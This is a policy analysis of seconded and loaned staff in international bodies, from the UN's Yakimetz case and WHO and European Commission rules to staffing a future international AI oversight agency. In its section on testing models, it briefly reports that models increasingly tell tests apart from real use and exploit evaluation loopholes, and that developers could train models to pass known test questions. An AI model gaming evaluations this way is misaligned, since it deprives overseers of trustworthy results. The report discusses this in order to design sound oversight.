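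A stronger objection is that the experts mostly worked on matters such as transport, research and competition. A government might care a lot about a fishing quota, but it is unlikely to threaten anyone's career over it, and few of the experts handled military secrets. There is some evidence from foreign policy. *The design of autonomy*, in the Journal of European Public Policy, reports that Thomas Henökl and Jarle Trondal found officials of the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, to be surprisingly independent of governments. However, those officials include permanent staff as well as people from national ministries, and diplomacy is quite different from inspecting a rival country's weapons plant.

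Researchers also know little about what happens after a loan ends. A project description from the Research Council of Norway notes that most studies looked at one institution at a time, and proposes what would have been the first comprehensive survey of returned experts. The study of the 51 former Dutch experts was a start, but the sample was small, the experts described their time in Brussels from memory, and the researchers found them by asking former experts to suggest others.

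### The Yakimetz case

The Soviet Union closely watched the staff it lent. For most of the Cold War it sent its nationals to the UN only on fixed-term secondments, not as career officials. The UN paid them and they took its oath, but they needed their government's agreement to stay. The case of one of them, Vladimir Yakimetz, reached the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court.

According to a legal summary by the United Nations (1987), Yakimetz joined the UN's Russian translation service in 1977 on a five-year contract and moved to its programme planning office in 1981. The UN then extended his contract by a year, to 26 December 1983, in a letter stating that he was on secondment from the Soviet government. On 8 February 1983 the head of his office told Yakimetz of his plan to request a further extension. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and the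 day after that resigned from his Soviet government positions.

The UN soon barred Yakimetz from its buildings, and kept him out for the rest of his contract. In November it told him it would not renew the contract. He relied on a 1982 General Assembly resolution, which promised staff with five years of good service "every reasonable consideration for a career appointment". In December the UN replied that his situation differed from that of most staff because his contract rested on a secondment. An aide to the Secretary-General told the New York Times that an extension had required Soviet consent and the Soviets had refused. Another senior official wrote to the paper that a person on loan goes back unless the government agrees otherwise. Yakimetz, however, was a member of the UN's own staff.

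Yakimetz took the case to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which settled disputes between the UN and its staff. In June 1984 it ruled against him, holding that he had no right to expect a renewal because extending a secondment required the government's consent. The Secretary-General could have offered him a career appointment instead, but did not have to. The tribunal accepted the Secretary-General's statement that he had given such an appointment reasonable consideration.

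The International Court of Justice reviewed the judgment in an advisory opinion of May 1987. It found unanimously that the tribunal had addressed whether any legal obstacle prevented further employment. By 11 votes to 3, it also found that the tribunal had made no error of law relating to the UN Charter. The Court was not retrying the case, and it acknowledged that the tribunal could have read the evidence differently and concluded that the secondment and the lack of Soviet consent had weighed more heavily than the Secretary-General was ready to admit.

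The dissenting judges thought no other reading was possible. Schwebel (1987), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, noted that Yakimetz had excellent performance ratings and that the UN never replied to his January 1984 application for a permanent post. Schwebel found no evidence that the Secretary-General had considered him at all, and asked how the UN could have been considering him for a career while barring him from its cafeteria. On the facts, the dissent is more convincing than the majority's opinion, which relied on the Secretary-General's own assurance after the event.

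The Court found no evidence that the Soviet government had put improper pressure on the Secretary-General. The government did not need to, because the secondment rules already let it veto any extension. Yakimetz had a UN salary, good ratings and a manager who wanted to keep him, but he still lost his job when he broke with his government. Other Soviet officials at the UN could infer that they would risk their jobs if they did the same.

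The case shows how much a government can control without paying anyone's salary. It does not show that Soviet secondees were disloyal to the UN, and Yakimetz can hardly have been serving Moscow by the end. It also helps explain why the Commission surveys look so different. A Dutch expert who annoyed the ministry risked a dull job in The Hague, while a Soviet official could lose the UN job as well and had far fewer alternatives at home. The UN's present rules still include the veto.

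### What strong states can do without loans

Governments can also influence an agency in other ways. They can press it to appoint their nationals, as Kleine notes, or threaten to withhold money. Dijkstra (2015), in *Shadow bureaucracies and the unilateral control of international secretariats*, describes how a state can pay its own officials at home to do the same analysis as the agency's staff, so that it does not depend on the options the staff set out.

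Such a shadow bureaucracy is expensive. Dijkstra expects it mainly from strong states whose preferences differ from everyone else's, because they have the most to gain from checking the agency's work. In one of his UN peacekeeping examples, UN officials said the United States did not discuss a draft resolution, even informally, with the UN staff who had planned the mission and would have to carry it out. A government that can write the mandate without consulting UN planners can shape the mandate without lending staff to the UN.

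Lending staff may add little to the strongest states' influence over decisions, and banning loans would not reduce that influence much. A medium-sized country that can spare one good officer, but cannot afford a department that duplicates the agency's work, may gain more from lending.

Dijkstra's argument applies less well to information that only the agency can obtain. Analysts in Washington or Beijing can assess a civil war themselves using embassies, satellites and the press, but they cannot so easily find out what an inspector saw inside a closed laboratory. To get that kind of information, even a great power may want one of its own people on the agency's staff.

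## Staff lent or paid for by companies and foundations

A company may be even more eager than a government to know what an inspector saw inside a closed laboratory, because it can use the information against a competitor. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Commission have decided to refuse most company offers of staff, although some routes remain open at each.

### How a company differs from a state as a lender

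An agency may regulate the company that lends it staff. The IAEA likewise inspects some of the governments that send it experts. But a government's interests in any one decision are usually mixed, because it has to consider patients, exporters and taxpayers, while the success or failure of a company that makes a single product may depend on one guideline.

Information is also easier for a company to turn into money. An engineer on loan who visits a rival's plant might learn that the rival tried a process and abandoned it. That knowledge could save the lender months of work, and the engineer will remember it without copying anything and despite any promise of confidentiality. Even an employee who never sees a rival's secrets can benefit the company by returning with an understanding of how the regulator thinks.

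Under the UN Charter, governments undertake not to influence the staff, and other members can confront a government that breaks this commitment. A company has made no such commitment and is not a member. No member state answers for it either, so its home government can say it is not involved. The agency can write obligations into a contract with the company, but it then has to enforce them alone.

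Loaned employees who own shares in their company have a further motive to soften a critical report. In the earlier model, an official had no career reason to do so if nobody at home would notice. Suppose the official is on loan from a company and owns €400,000 of its shares. If a critical report would cut the share price by 5%, softening it saves the official €20,000, even if nobody at the company finds out. That is more than the €17,000 that held the official back in the first example. These numbers are invented. The agency can remove this motive by making people sell their shares or by not assigning them to the case.

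The surveys of national experts at the Commission are little help in judging the use of staff lent by companies because, as Trondal and colleagues note, the experts typically came from public administrations.

### What the World Health Organization allows

WHO's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), which member states adopted after months of negotiation, rules out secondments from the private sector. A secondee becomes a member of WHO's staff but keeps a job at the lending organisation. The lender covers the cost, either by paying the person directly or by sending WHO the money plus 13% for overheads.

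The Framework defines the private sector broadly, to include business associations, state-owned firms that act commercially, and bodies that are not "at arm's length" from their commercial sponsors. WHO can also classify a charity or university as private if companies have enough influence over it, through funding or otherwise. WHO has no dealings with the tobacco and arms industries.

Non-governmental organisations, foundations and universities may lend staff. Governments could not agree on the terms during the negotiations, according to Gopakumar (2017), in *WHO*, an article for the campaign group Third World Network. They gave the Director-General a list of points to cover and asked for detailed criteria. The criteria that came back a year later differed from the list:

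| What member states listed in 2016 | What the 2017 criteria provided |
|---|---|
| No managerial "and/or sensitive" positions | No managerial positions, and none that involve validating or approving WHO's norms and standards |
| Equitable geographical distribution | The lender considers gender and geographical diversity |
| Openness about the positions sought, including public announcements | The Director-General waives competitive selection; the lender proposes at least three candidates where possible |
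| No more than two years | No more than two years |

Removing the word "sensitive" caused the most trouble. Gopakumar objected that someone from a foundation could now help prepare a health standard, as long as someone else approved it. The Framework supports the objection because it treats gathering information and drafting the text as part of setting a standard. Drafters make many of the choices before the text reaches the person who approves it.

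At the World Health Assembly in May 2017, Brazil, India and Egypt objected that the word "sensitive" was missing from the criteria. Ian Smith, a senior WHO official, replied that WHO took sensitive positions to be mainly those involving sensitive information, which might be proprietary or related to standards (Saez 2017, *Industry, NGOs On Staff At WHO?*). That definition is reasonable, but the criteria do not exclude such positions. Smith accepted that WHO should be clearer in future. The Assembly then noted the document instead of approving it, and WHO's lawyer said the record of the meeting would include the objections.

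The European Union warned that secondees might become regular staff after their loans ended. WHO's head of personnel said secondees would be ineligible for most international posts once a new staff rotation system began in 2019. Zimbabwe wanted a waiting period for people from industries that harm public health. The United States worried instead that WHO would turn away useful partners on mere suspicion.

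WHO's staff manual adds some useful restrictions. Secondees should not supervise anyone and may not act as liaison with their own employer. They must declare their interests, and WHO investigates the lender and assesses the risks of each loan. WHO must list each loan from a non-state lender in a public register and justify it in an annual report. Secondees from governments can stay for up to five years, and those from non-state lenders for up to two.

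The manual also requires the lender to guarantee the secondee a job to return to. This discourages lenders from using loans to place people permanently at WHO, but it preserves the tie between secondee and lender that worried Hammarskjöld.

### What happened after the ban

Formal loans from non-state lenders were rare in the one year for which WHO gave details. WHO's *Engagement with non-State actors* (2018) lists three secondees in July 2018. A Japanese university lent one to work on hepatitis. The Gates Foundation lent another to help make the polio programme more transparent and accountable, and the United Nations Foundation lent a strategist to help the polio campaign approach donors.

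None of the three came from a company, and none appears to have been setting health standards. But the Gates Foundation is a leading funder of polio eradication, so its employee was helping to improve the accountability of a programme that had to report to the foundation on how it spent the foundation's money. The foundation had a legitimate interest in better reporting, though other donors and the countries with polio cases might have wanted different things reported.

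Third World Network's *WHO* (2020) describes another route, "nil-remuneration contracts", under which WHO treats someone as a consultant and a third party pays. In a 2019 example, the Gates Foundation paid a company, Preva Group, for work that WHO valued at $415,000. The contract required Preva to make an employee available part-time at WHO's headquarters. Third World Network calls this a back-door secondment.

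WHO's position has some basis in the Framework, which allows outsiders to donate services under a contract. But the Framework excludes secondments from that category, so the arrangement's legality depends on whether it is really a secondment. In practice it looks much like one, because a company's employee works at WHO while someone else pays, and as a consultant the person does not have the duties of a staff member. The main difference is that the money came from a foundation, Preva's client, and not from Preva itself, so the foundation may be more of a concern than Preva.

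Third World Network overstates its evidence when it cites a footnote in a WHO report to show that other companies had such contracts. The footnote attributed the "vast majority" of the contracts to universities and foundations. The rest could involve companies, non-governmental organisations or both.

The same WHO report, for early 2020, gave no number of secondees and no names. It stated only that WHO had reviewed every proposed secondment for compliance, and did not give the justification for the loans that member states had asked for.

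A company can also lend staff through a charity. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, pointed out in 2017 that someone could move from a company to a non-profit body and from there straight to WHO. WHO's staff manual requires secondees to be employed by the lender before the loan, but sets no minimum period of employment. WHO could stop some of this by classifying industry-funded charities as private. Gopakumar (2023), in *WHO*, wrote that the organisation had not yet reclassified any and that many with substantial company funding still counted as non-governmental organisations.

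These accounts come mostly from campaigners who wanted tighter rules from the start, and they do not show that a secondee changed a WHO decision. They do suggest that banning one kind of contract makes the others more attractive, especially when money is short. In January 2026 NCD Alliance, which campaigns on diseases such as cancer and diabetes, expressed concern in its *158th Executive Board Individual Statement* (2026) about a growing number of proposals for WHO to work with companies. It urged WHO to keep to the Framework despite its financial difficulties. The statement was about company partnerships in general, not secondments.

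### Company-paid experts at the European Commission

The European Commission borrowed staff from companies openly, but few people outside it seem to have noticed. In *Conflicts of Interests in the EU*, Hoedeman (2008) said on behalf of a coalition of campaign groups that 33 people on the payrolls of private firms had been working at the Commission as seconded national experts. Two German journalists had revealed this in the book *Der gekaufte Staat* ("The Bought State"). Hoedeman's worst example was an employee of a German coal producer who helped write a Commission strategy paper on the future use of coal.

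The 33 were about 3% of the national experts at the Commission. The coal case shows why even this small number is not very reassuring, since one person can draft a paper. Hoedeman did not say what the employee wrote or whether it stayed in the final text.

Hoedeman asked whether the Commission had assessed and approved these people, and by what criteria. Part of the answer is in a later decision by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the Commission's 2006 rules, experts "should also be available from the private or voluntary sector". The Commission's head of personnel had to authorise each one, but the rules set no criteria for doing so.

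The European Parliament questioned the practice, and in January 2008 Siim Kallas, the commissioner responsible for staff, suspended new loans of company staff. The European Commission's *Rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008), which took effect a year later, normally require experts to come from a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation, so that private interests do not compromise the Commission's independence. Experts must also have worked for that employer for at least 12 months, which makes it harder for a company to place someone by first moving them to a cooperative public body.

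The rules contain three exceptions:

- Independent universities and research organisations may lend staff if they do not distribute profits.
- A body that is "in fact part of the public sector" may lend if legislation or regulation created it, most of its money is public, and less than half of its activity competes on the market.
- The commissioner for personnel may exceptionally accept someone from an employer that fails these tests.

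The last of these could allow a company to lend staff. The commissioner has to report regularly on the provision's use, but only to the other commissioners. The provision is still in an unofficial European Commission text that includes the 2010 amendments. The Commission's undated *SNE Privacy Statement* mentions only experts from public administrations and intergovernmental organisations, so company loans may now be rare or non-existent, though a privacy notice is weak evidence of that.

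The Commission's check for conflicts of interest relies heavily on the people who might have one. Before a loan starts, the Commission describes the duties to the expert and the employer and asks both to confirm in writing that they know of no reason against the loan. The coal producer might have signed this sincerely, believing that its employee was the best-informed person available.

The Ombudsman's decision, in March 2010, arose from the awkward way the Commission introduced the ban. A Greek lawyer in private practice had interviewed for a post in the trade department, which told him in early 2008 that he had been successful but still needed authorisation, and warned him not to resign yet. He resigned anyway and went to Brussels to look for a flat. The Commission then refused him under a policy it had not formally announced to its own departments.

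The Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission had acted inconsistently by failing to inform those departments. The finding did not concern conflicts of interest. The Ombudsman also knew of no law against treating experts from the public and private sectors differently, which helps an agency that wants to exclude companies. The lawyer had in any case made himself ineligible by resigning, since only someone with an employer can be on loan.

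### Borrowing technologists in the United States

The US government has been more willing to take people from companies. In December 2025, its Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Most would be early in their careers, but partner companies, including Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI, could also nominate experienced managers, who would take leave from their jobs. The government would employ and pay everyone hired, so the managers would be in a similar position to UN secondees.

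Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal law on conflicts of interest, forbids federal employees to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests. The ban also covers matters that affect the financial interests of their outside employer, or of any employer they are negotiating with or have arranged to join. A manager on leave from a cloud computing company therefore could not help award a contract for which that company was bidding, unless the government granted a waiver. Another section generally forbids an outside employer to top up a federal salary.

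These rules have more force than a declaration of interest because breaking them is a crime. But the partner companies also agreed to consider Tech Force members for jobs afterwards. An engineer who only hopes to work for one of these companies has no negotiation or arrangement to disclose, but may still be reluctant to offend it.

The Defense Department has a separate exchange programme under section 1599g of title 10, in which people stay on their company's payroll. The programme bars them from seeing trade secrets or other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to that company. This rule suits company loans better than a general promise of confidentiality does, because it keeps the information from the person on loan. However, that person may be the one best able to judge what the company would find valuable.

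An older law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some non-profit bodies, but not from ordinary companies. WHO and the Commission have much the same limits on who can lend them staff.

An international agency could copy these rules but would find them harder to enforce. It has no prosecutors, and would depend on a staff member's home country to punish them for helping one of that country's companies.

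### Whether the skills exist anywhere else

The case for borrowing staff from companies is that some skills are too new to have spread. A company that has built a new kind of factory or AI model may employ the only people who have seen it go wrong. They are often too expensive for an agency to hire, and their knowledge dates quickly once they leave the company. A series of short loans could keep the agency more up to date than one permanent appointment could.

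Consultants are the most obvious alternative. The agency pays them and sets the task, but they have other clients. The European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration* describes how the Commission paid an investment management company for a study in an area where the company had business interests. EU procurement law now excludes bidders with professional conflicts of interest. In a very new field, that could exclude everyone who knows the subject.

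When an agency hires a company's former employees, the company no longer controls their salaries. The agency can also require them to sell their shares, and it gets their full attention. They may still want to return to the industry, so the agency needs rules about their next job and must be willing to apply them. The Commission's record of applying such rules is discouraging. Daniel Freund (2022), a member of the European Parliament, quotes the Ombudsman's finding that in a sample of 100 decisions from 2019 to 2021, the Commission prohibited only two activities. Many of the requests may have been harmless, but the Ombudsman called for a more robust approach to senior staff who move to private-sector jobs.

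WHO and the Commission both accept university staff, who are probably the best substitute for company staff where the science is public. They are less useful where only companies have the equipment, and a professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grant may be no more independent than that company's employees. WHO's test, which considers who funds and influences a lender, is the right one as long as WHO applies it.

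An agency can also take a company's advice without giving the company access to its files. WHO's Framework provides for hearings, at which outsiders present evidence and answer questions but do not join the debate. WHO should invite all interested parties on the same basis and publish what they say where possible. Competitors can correct a company that misleads a hearing about its own product, but they cannot correct the same advice when the company's employee gives it in an office. The agency still needs staff who know enough to ask good questions.

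People who serve only as advisers can still have conflicts of interest. In an inquiry into the appointment of the European Commission's special advisers, the European Ombudsman explained that they work part-time and often keep jobs in companies or law firms. Hoedeman reported that one of them, Étienne Davignon, advised on African development while he was vice-president of Suez, a water and energy company. The Commission's answers did not make clear whether Davignon had any part in decisions that affected Suez. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), a campaign group, the Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should "establish its own view" of an adviser's conflicts rather than rely on the adviser's.

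The alternatives work least well when the agency needs someone with recent industry experience to examine a company's confidential work. A competitor's engineer would be the most useful person to send, but the company would have the most reason to refuse that person. It is better to use a former industry employee on an agency contract who owns no shares and must wait a long time before returning to the industry, even if some of that person's knowledge is out of date. Company loans are easier to defend for building test equipment or training the agency's inspectors, because this work need not involve anyone else's secrets. The agency's own staff would still have to check whether the equipment missed faults in the lender's products.

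## Staffing an international body that oversees AI

Several organisations already do international work on AI, mainly writing scientific reports and testing AI models, and most of them rely on people employed elsewhere. None of them sends inspectors into data centres around the world, so the experience of the UN and the IAEA is still the best guide to staffing a body that does.

### Who staffs the existing bodies

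The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and published its first report in July 2026. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may be a UN employee. As UN experts on mission, they have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

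The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes membership of the Panel as "a non-remunerated position", so most members presumably earn a salary elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, told the Assembly in June that most members had two or three meetings a week, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). An employer that allows this is in effect lending the UN part of a scientist's time.

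The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources". The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists a secretariat of 21 people: nine from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, three drafters from the United Nations University, and nine rapporteurs from elsewhere in the UN. The digital office has few posts of its own. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* reports that ACABQ, a UN budget advisory committee, advised against ten new posts for it in 2024 and the Fifth Committee followed this advice. The office depends heavily on voluntary funding, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI*.

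The Panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund, the Omidyar Network Fund. The secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its job without them. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the UN has not disclosed how much each donor gave or on what conditions, and has not published individual members' declarations of interest. They stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. They want donors to pay into a pool instead of earmarking their gifts. They also want a firewall between the Panel's science and its secretariat, because the digital office has its own policy mandate.

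Under the UN's existing arrangement, the three drafters answer to the Panel on content and to their university only for administration. The preliminary report describes no similar arrangement for the rapporteurs, some of whom come from organisations with their own AI programmes, such as UNESCO.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a separate publication, grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with full discretion over its content. Most of the writers come from universities and research institutes. The report's secretariat consists of nine people from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. At least three people, including Bengio, work on both this report and the UN Panel.

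The procedures for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final say on the writers and the wording. The secretariat recruits the writers and advises the chair on whom to choose. British officials therefore have some influence over a report meant to serve more than 30 countries and organisations, although outside reviewers and the chair's authority limit that influence.

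The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It is part of the European Commission, so its permanent staff are Commission employees, and it can borrow national experts under the Commission's rules. Most of the bodies in the international network of AI safety institutes belong to national governments, which employ their staff.

Britain's institute is a promising example of hiring AI specialists on public pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill.

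Staff loans between the institutes seem to have developed slowly. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published under the British institute's earlier name, announced a partnership that would enable secondments to and from its Canadian counterpart. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (October 2026) still referred to "exploring staff exchanges".

### The call for independent oversight

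On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither account mentions who would employ the people doing this work.

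Proposals for an AI agency have so far focused on what it should do. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, from the advisory body that recommended the Panel, proposed an AI office within the UN Secretariat and discussed an agency as an open question. The most specific staffing proposals, from Tucker and colleagues, concern a panel that writes reports.

A body set up in a year would face strong pressure to borrow staff, as UNSCOM did. AI expertise is concentrated in very few places. The Panel's preliminary report cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

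The United States may not want to lend anyone. It strongly objected when the Assembly approved the Panel, according to the Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Two Americans serve on the Panel anyway, because members join as individuals. This is an advantage of direct contracts that the earlier cases did not show. A government that dislikes an agency can decline to lend its officials, but it has less control over whether a private citizen takes a job there.

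### Matching arrangements to tasks

AI bodies are too new to provide evidence of which tasks can safely be given to staff on loan. The table's judgements are inferred from the earlier cases, especially the UN's peacekeeping loans, the IAEA's experts and the Iraq inspections.

| Task | What a lender could gain | How well others can check the work | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Influence over what a report emphasises or omits | Well for what it includes, poorly for what it omits | Unpaid experts and loans, with published interests |
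| Standards | Rules that suit its own companies | Fairly well, if drafts are public | Loans for technical advice; the body's own staff write the drafts |
| Model evaluation | Test questions, and ways around a model's safeguards | Partly, by repeating the tests | Loans to build tests; the body's own staff run them |
| Inspection of data centres and developers | Trade secrets and signs of military capacity | Poorly, away from the site | Contracts with the body, and a roster of trained specialists |
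| Incident handling | Early news of a weakness that nobody has fixed | Poorly at first, better afterwards | The body's own staff; loans for closed cases |
| Findings of breach | A softer or harsher verdict | Fairly well, if the reasons and evidence are public | Career staff with no job to return to |

### Reports and standards

A scientist lent to write an assessment learns few secrets, because bodies such as the UN Panel only review existing research. The scientist can still affect what the report covers. Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and so little to the harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members, though they do not doubt those members' integrity.

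Consensus makes it easier to keep a finding out than to get one in. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, told the Assembly that what the members had agreed on was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A member who wanted to protect a government or company could keep a finding out just by repeatedly asking for more evidence, as careful scientists also do. Readers can check the published claims against the research they cite, but that won't show them which claims the members dropped.

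A record of disagreements would help more than a ban on loaned staff. The procedures for the *International AI Safety Report* let national advisers have their dissent noted in a footnote or appendix. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish competing views too. They also point out that the Panel relies heavily on evidence from developers, who can therefore influence its conclusions without lending it staff.

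Standards have more direct commercial consequences. Suppose a body requires safety tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and a company plans a model 10% above that limit. An expert on loan from the company's home government could exempt the model by persuading colleagues to raise the limit by 20%. The expert might have a good technical reason for the change. If the draft were public, rival companies and other governments would probably notice it.

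The World Health Organization lets secondees help to draft its standards but not approve them. An AI body could easily be stricter by having its own staff write the standards and taking only written comments from loaned experts. Governments would still have other ways to influence the body. For example, Britain and Canada plan to work together on AI security standards, and could bring it a finished draft without lending it any staff.

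### Testing models

An evaluator tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The evaluator needs the test questions, access to the model and, often, ways to get past its safeguards. All three would interest the evaluator's home government or company. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them harmlessly without removing the underlying ability.

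Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This has probably made it more important to keep test designs secret, because a developer that knew the designs could, even by accident, make a model better at recognising the tests.

An evaluator can also influence the result by not trying very hard. Someone who finds a dangerous ability can demonstrate it. If an evaluator finds nothing, the ability may not exist, or the evaluator may have been careless or loyal to the developer's government. Others can repeat an automated test from its records, but they cannot easily tell how many other approaches a more determined evaluator would have tried.

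A second team reduces this risk. Suppose a diligent team would miss a model's dangerous ability 20% of the time, and a team that holds back would miss it 60% of the time. If a diligent second team independently repeats the work of the team that holds back, both would miss the ability only 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2). These figures are invented, and the real improvement would be smaller because teams trained in the same methods tend to miss the same things.

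People on loan could safely build many of the tests and train the body's staff to run them. The body could also use the British institute's evaluation tools, which AI safety groups around the world already use, instead of building everything itself. The body's own staff could write the final questions, which the lent experts would never see, and run the tests. If the body needed an outside specialist for the test itself, a sensible minimum would be the IAEA's rule for cost-free experts, under which the specialist would join the staff before seeing anything confidential, even if a donor paid the salary.

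Nationality is harder to deal with. An American lent to the body might go easy on an American model, and a Chinese developer would be unlikely to welcome the same person. The body could use evaluators from other countries, but few have many suitable people, and those that do may not look neutral. Britain and Canada, for instance, intend to share sensitive reports on AI security through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. If the body also depended on companies' goodwill for access, a company could use an evaluator's nationality or employer as a reason to refuse.

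### Inspections and incidents

An inspector might count the chips in a data centre or check a developer's records of a training run. The inspector would also learn how the company arranges and protects its equipment, who its customers are, and perhaps a training method that rivals would value highly.

Some data centres may serve both civilian and military customers. The UN Panel's mandate excludes military AI, but an inspectorate would find the subject harder to avoid, because the same chips can run both kinds of work. If inspectors were on another government's payroll, a government with something to hide would have an obvious excuse to refuse them, as Iraq did.

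UNMOVIC's short contracts and roster of trained specialists are the best available model for hiring someone like a chip designer. The contract should include a long ban on working for a competitor, and the body would have to pay specialists to accept it. Teams of inspectors from rival countries would help with counting, since both inspectors can read the same meter, but they would do less to protect a training method, because both could take it home.

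The most confidential details of an AI incident are usually sensitive for only a short time. For example, a developer might report that someone has found a way to make its model write working attack software. Until the developer fixes the fault, the report could help others cause harm, and an official on loan could send it to their own government within an hour. A lifelong promise of confidentiality gives little protection against a leak that does its damage in two days. Once the fault is fixed, the report is mainly useful for learning, and staff on loan could study it with little risk.

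The official who receives the report can also affect the response by classing the incident as minor. The developer may welcome this, so a second official should review each decision. Companies would also report less if they thought a rival's government was reading their reports, and the near misses Guterres wants to hear about are the easiest to hide.

Borrowing staff is also most justified during a large incident, when the body might need 50 more people by the end of the week. It could keep a list of specialists who have already signed contracts and passed its checks. Governments could also send their experts directly to the affected country to help with repairs, so that those experts wouldn't have access to the body's files on other incidents.

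### Findings of breach

An official who drafts a finding that a company or state broke the rules can influence the outcome far more than the inspectors can, though the official may see no more secrets than they did. A favourable finding could be worth billions to a developer, so a home employer would have much more reason to reward or punish the official than in the Commission's routine work. The Yakimetz case shows that a UN salary would not be enough protection if the official's government could veto a contract extension.

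These jobs suit career staff who have no employer to return to and who would face a long ban on joining any company they had judged. Publishing the reasons for their judgments would let outsiders check the logic but not the confidential evidence, so the member states' board might appoint a few reviewers to read all of that evidence.

Barring loaned staff from writing findings achieves little if they produced the evidence. If a loaned evaluator reports that a model is harmless, the independent official writing the finding may have no evidence to contradict the report. The body's own staff should therefore repeat any test on which a finding depends, including tests that found no problem.

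### A body of 200 specialists

Suppose a new body needs 200 specialists. It employs 120 and borrows 80, with 40 coming from one state and five from each of eight others. The largest lender then supplies 20% of the specialists and half of those on loan. Each of the other lenders supplies 2.5% of all the specialists.

Suppose the largest lender recalls its 40 people from a body with 200 specialists, giving a month's notice, as the UN's standard agreement allows. If replacements take a year to arrive, the body loses about a fifth of a year's specialist work. The loss could be uneven, because lenders with strong AI industries would probably supply evaluators rather than accountants. If 30 of the 40 work in a testing team of 50, that team loses 60% of its people and can test about ten models a year instead of 25. The other teams lose ten of their 150 specialists, or less than 7%.

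We assume that a specialist on public pay costs $250,000 a year, including benefits. The United Nations' proposed 2026 budget came to about $279,000 per post, but that covered every expense, not just pay. Britain's science department offered £174,000 for a director general for AI, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*, so even very senior public jobs pay modestly by AI industry standards. For industry pay, we assume $1 million, a round number for illustration, though individual packages vary enormously.

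| Specialists | Number | Yearly cost at public pay | Yearly cost at industry pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body's own | 120 | $30 million | $120 million |
| On loan from the largest lender | 40 | $10 million | $40 million |
| On loan from the eight others | 40 | $10 million | $40 million |
| All 200 | 200 | $50 million | $200 million |

The whole group would cost about 1.4% of the UN's regular budget for 2026 at public pay and nearly 6% at industry pay, excluding the computers needed for testing. The body might need to match industry pay for only a few people. Paying 20 people industry salaries and the other 180 public salaries would cost $65 million, although those 180 might resent earning a quarter as much as the 20.

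On these figures, whether a government would save money by lending depends on what replacements would cost. Assume that the largest lender pays its officials public salaries, so its 40 loans cost it $10 million a year. Assume also that it would pay 22% of any assessed budget, the ceiling at the UN. If the body hired replacements for all 80 people on loan at public pay, the lender's share would be $4.4 million. Lending would cost it more than twice as much, so if it still preferred to lend, it would have another reason, such as choosing the people or learning what they learn. At industry pay, its share would be $17.6 million, and lending would be cheaper. The two options cost the same when each replacement costs about $570,000 a year.

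### Four ways to staff the body

A new AI body could start fastest by borrowing staff freely, which would matter if it faced an emergency like UNSCOM's. The lenders would pay $20 million a year in salaries that the members had not yet agreed to fund. But the body could come to rely on loaned staff, as the UN's peacekeeping department did in the 1990s. It would also keep losing knowledge even if no lender recalled its staff. If loans lasted two years on average, 40 people would leave each year, as many as the largest lender could withdraw at once, though their departures would be spread out.

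The second design allows loans with an end date, as resolution 51/243 does at the UN, but also keeps people on loan out of certain jobs. From the first day, an AI body could bar them from inspections, live incidents and findings of breach. It would then need enough staff of its own to fill those jobs. With 120 such staff, it could fill 90 barred jobs and have 30 people left for other work. If 150 jobs were barred, 30 would stay empty while lent specialists in other offices had too little to do.

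End dates for loans are easy to miss when recruitment is slow, as it was at the UN's war crimes tribunals. To replace 80 loaned staff over three years, the body would have to hire about 27 people a year on top of its ordinary recruitment. If the founding agreement permits loans, it should therefore also commit members to paying for the replacement posts. Otherwise managers will have to choose between extending the loans and stopping the work, and they will nearly always extend the loans.

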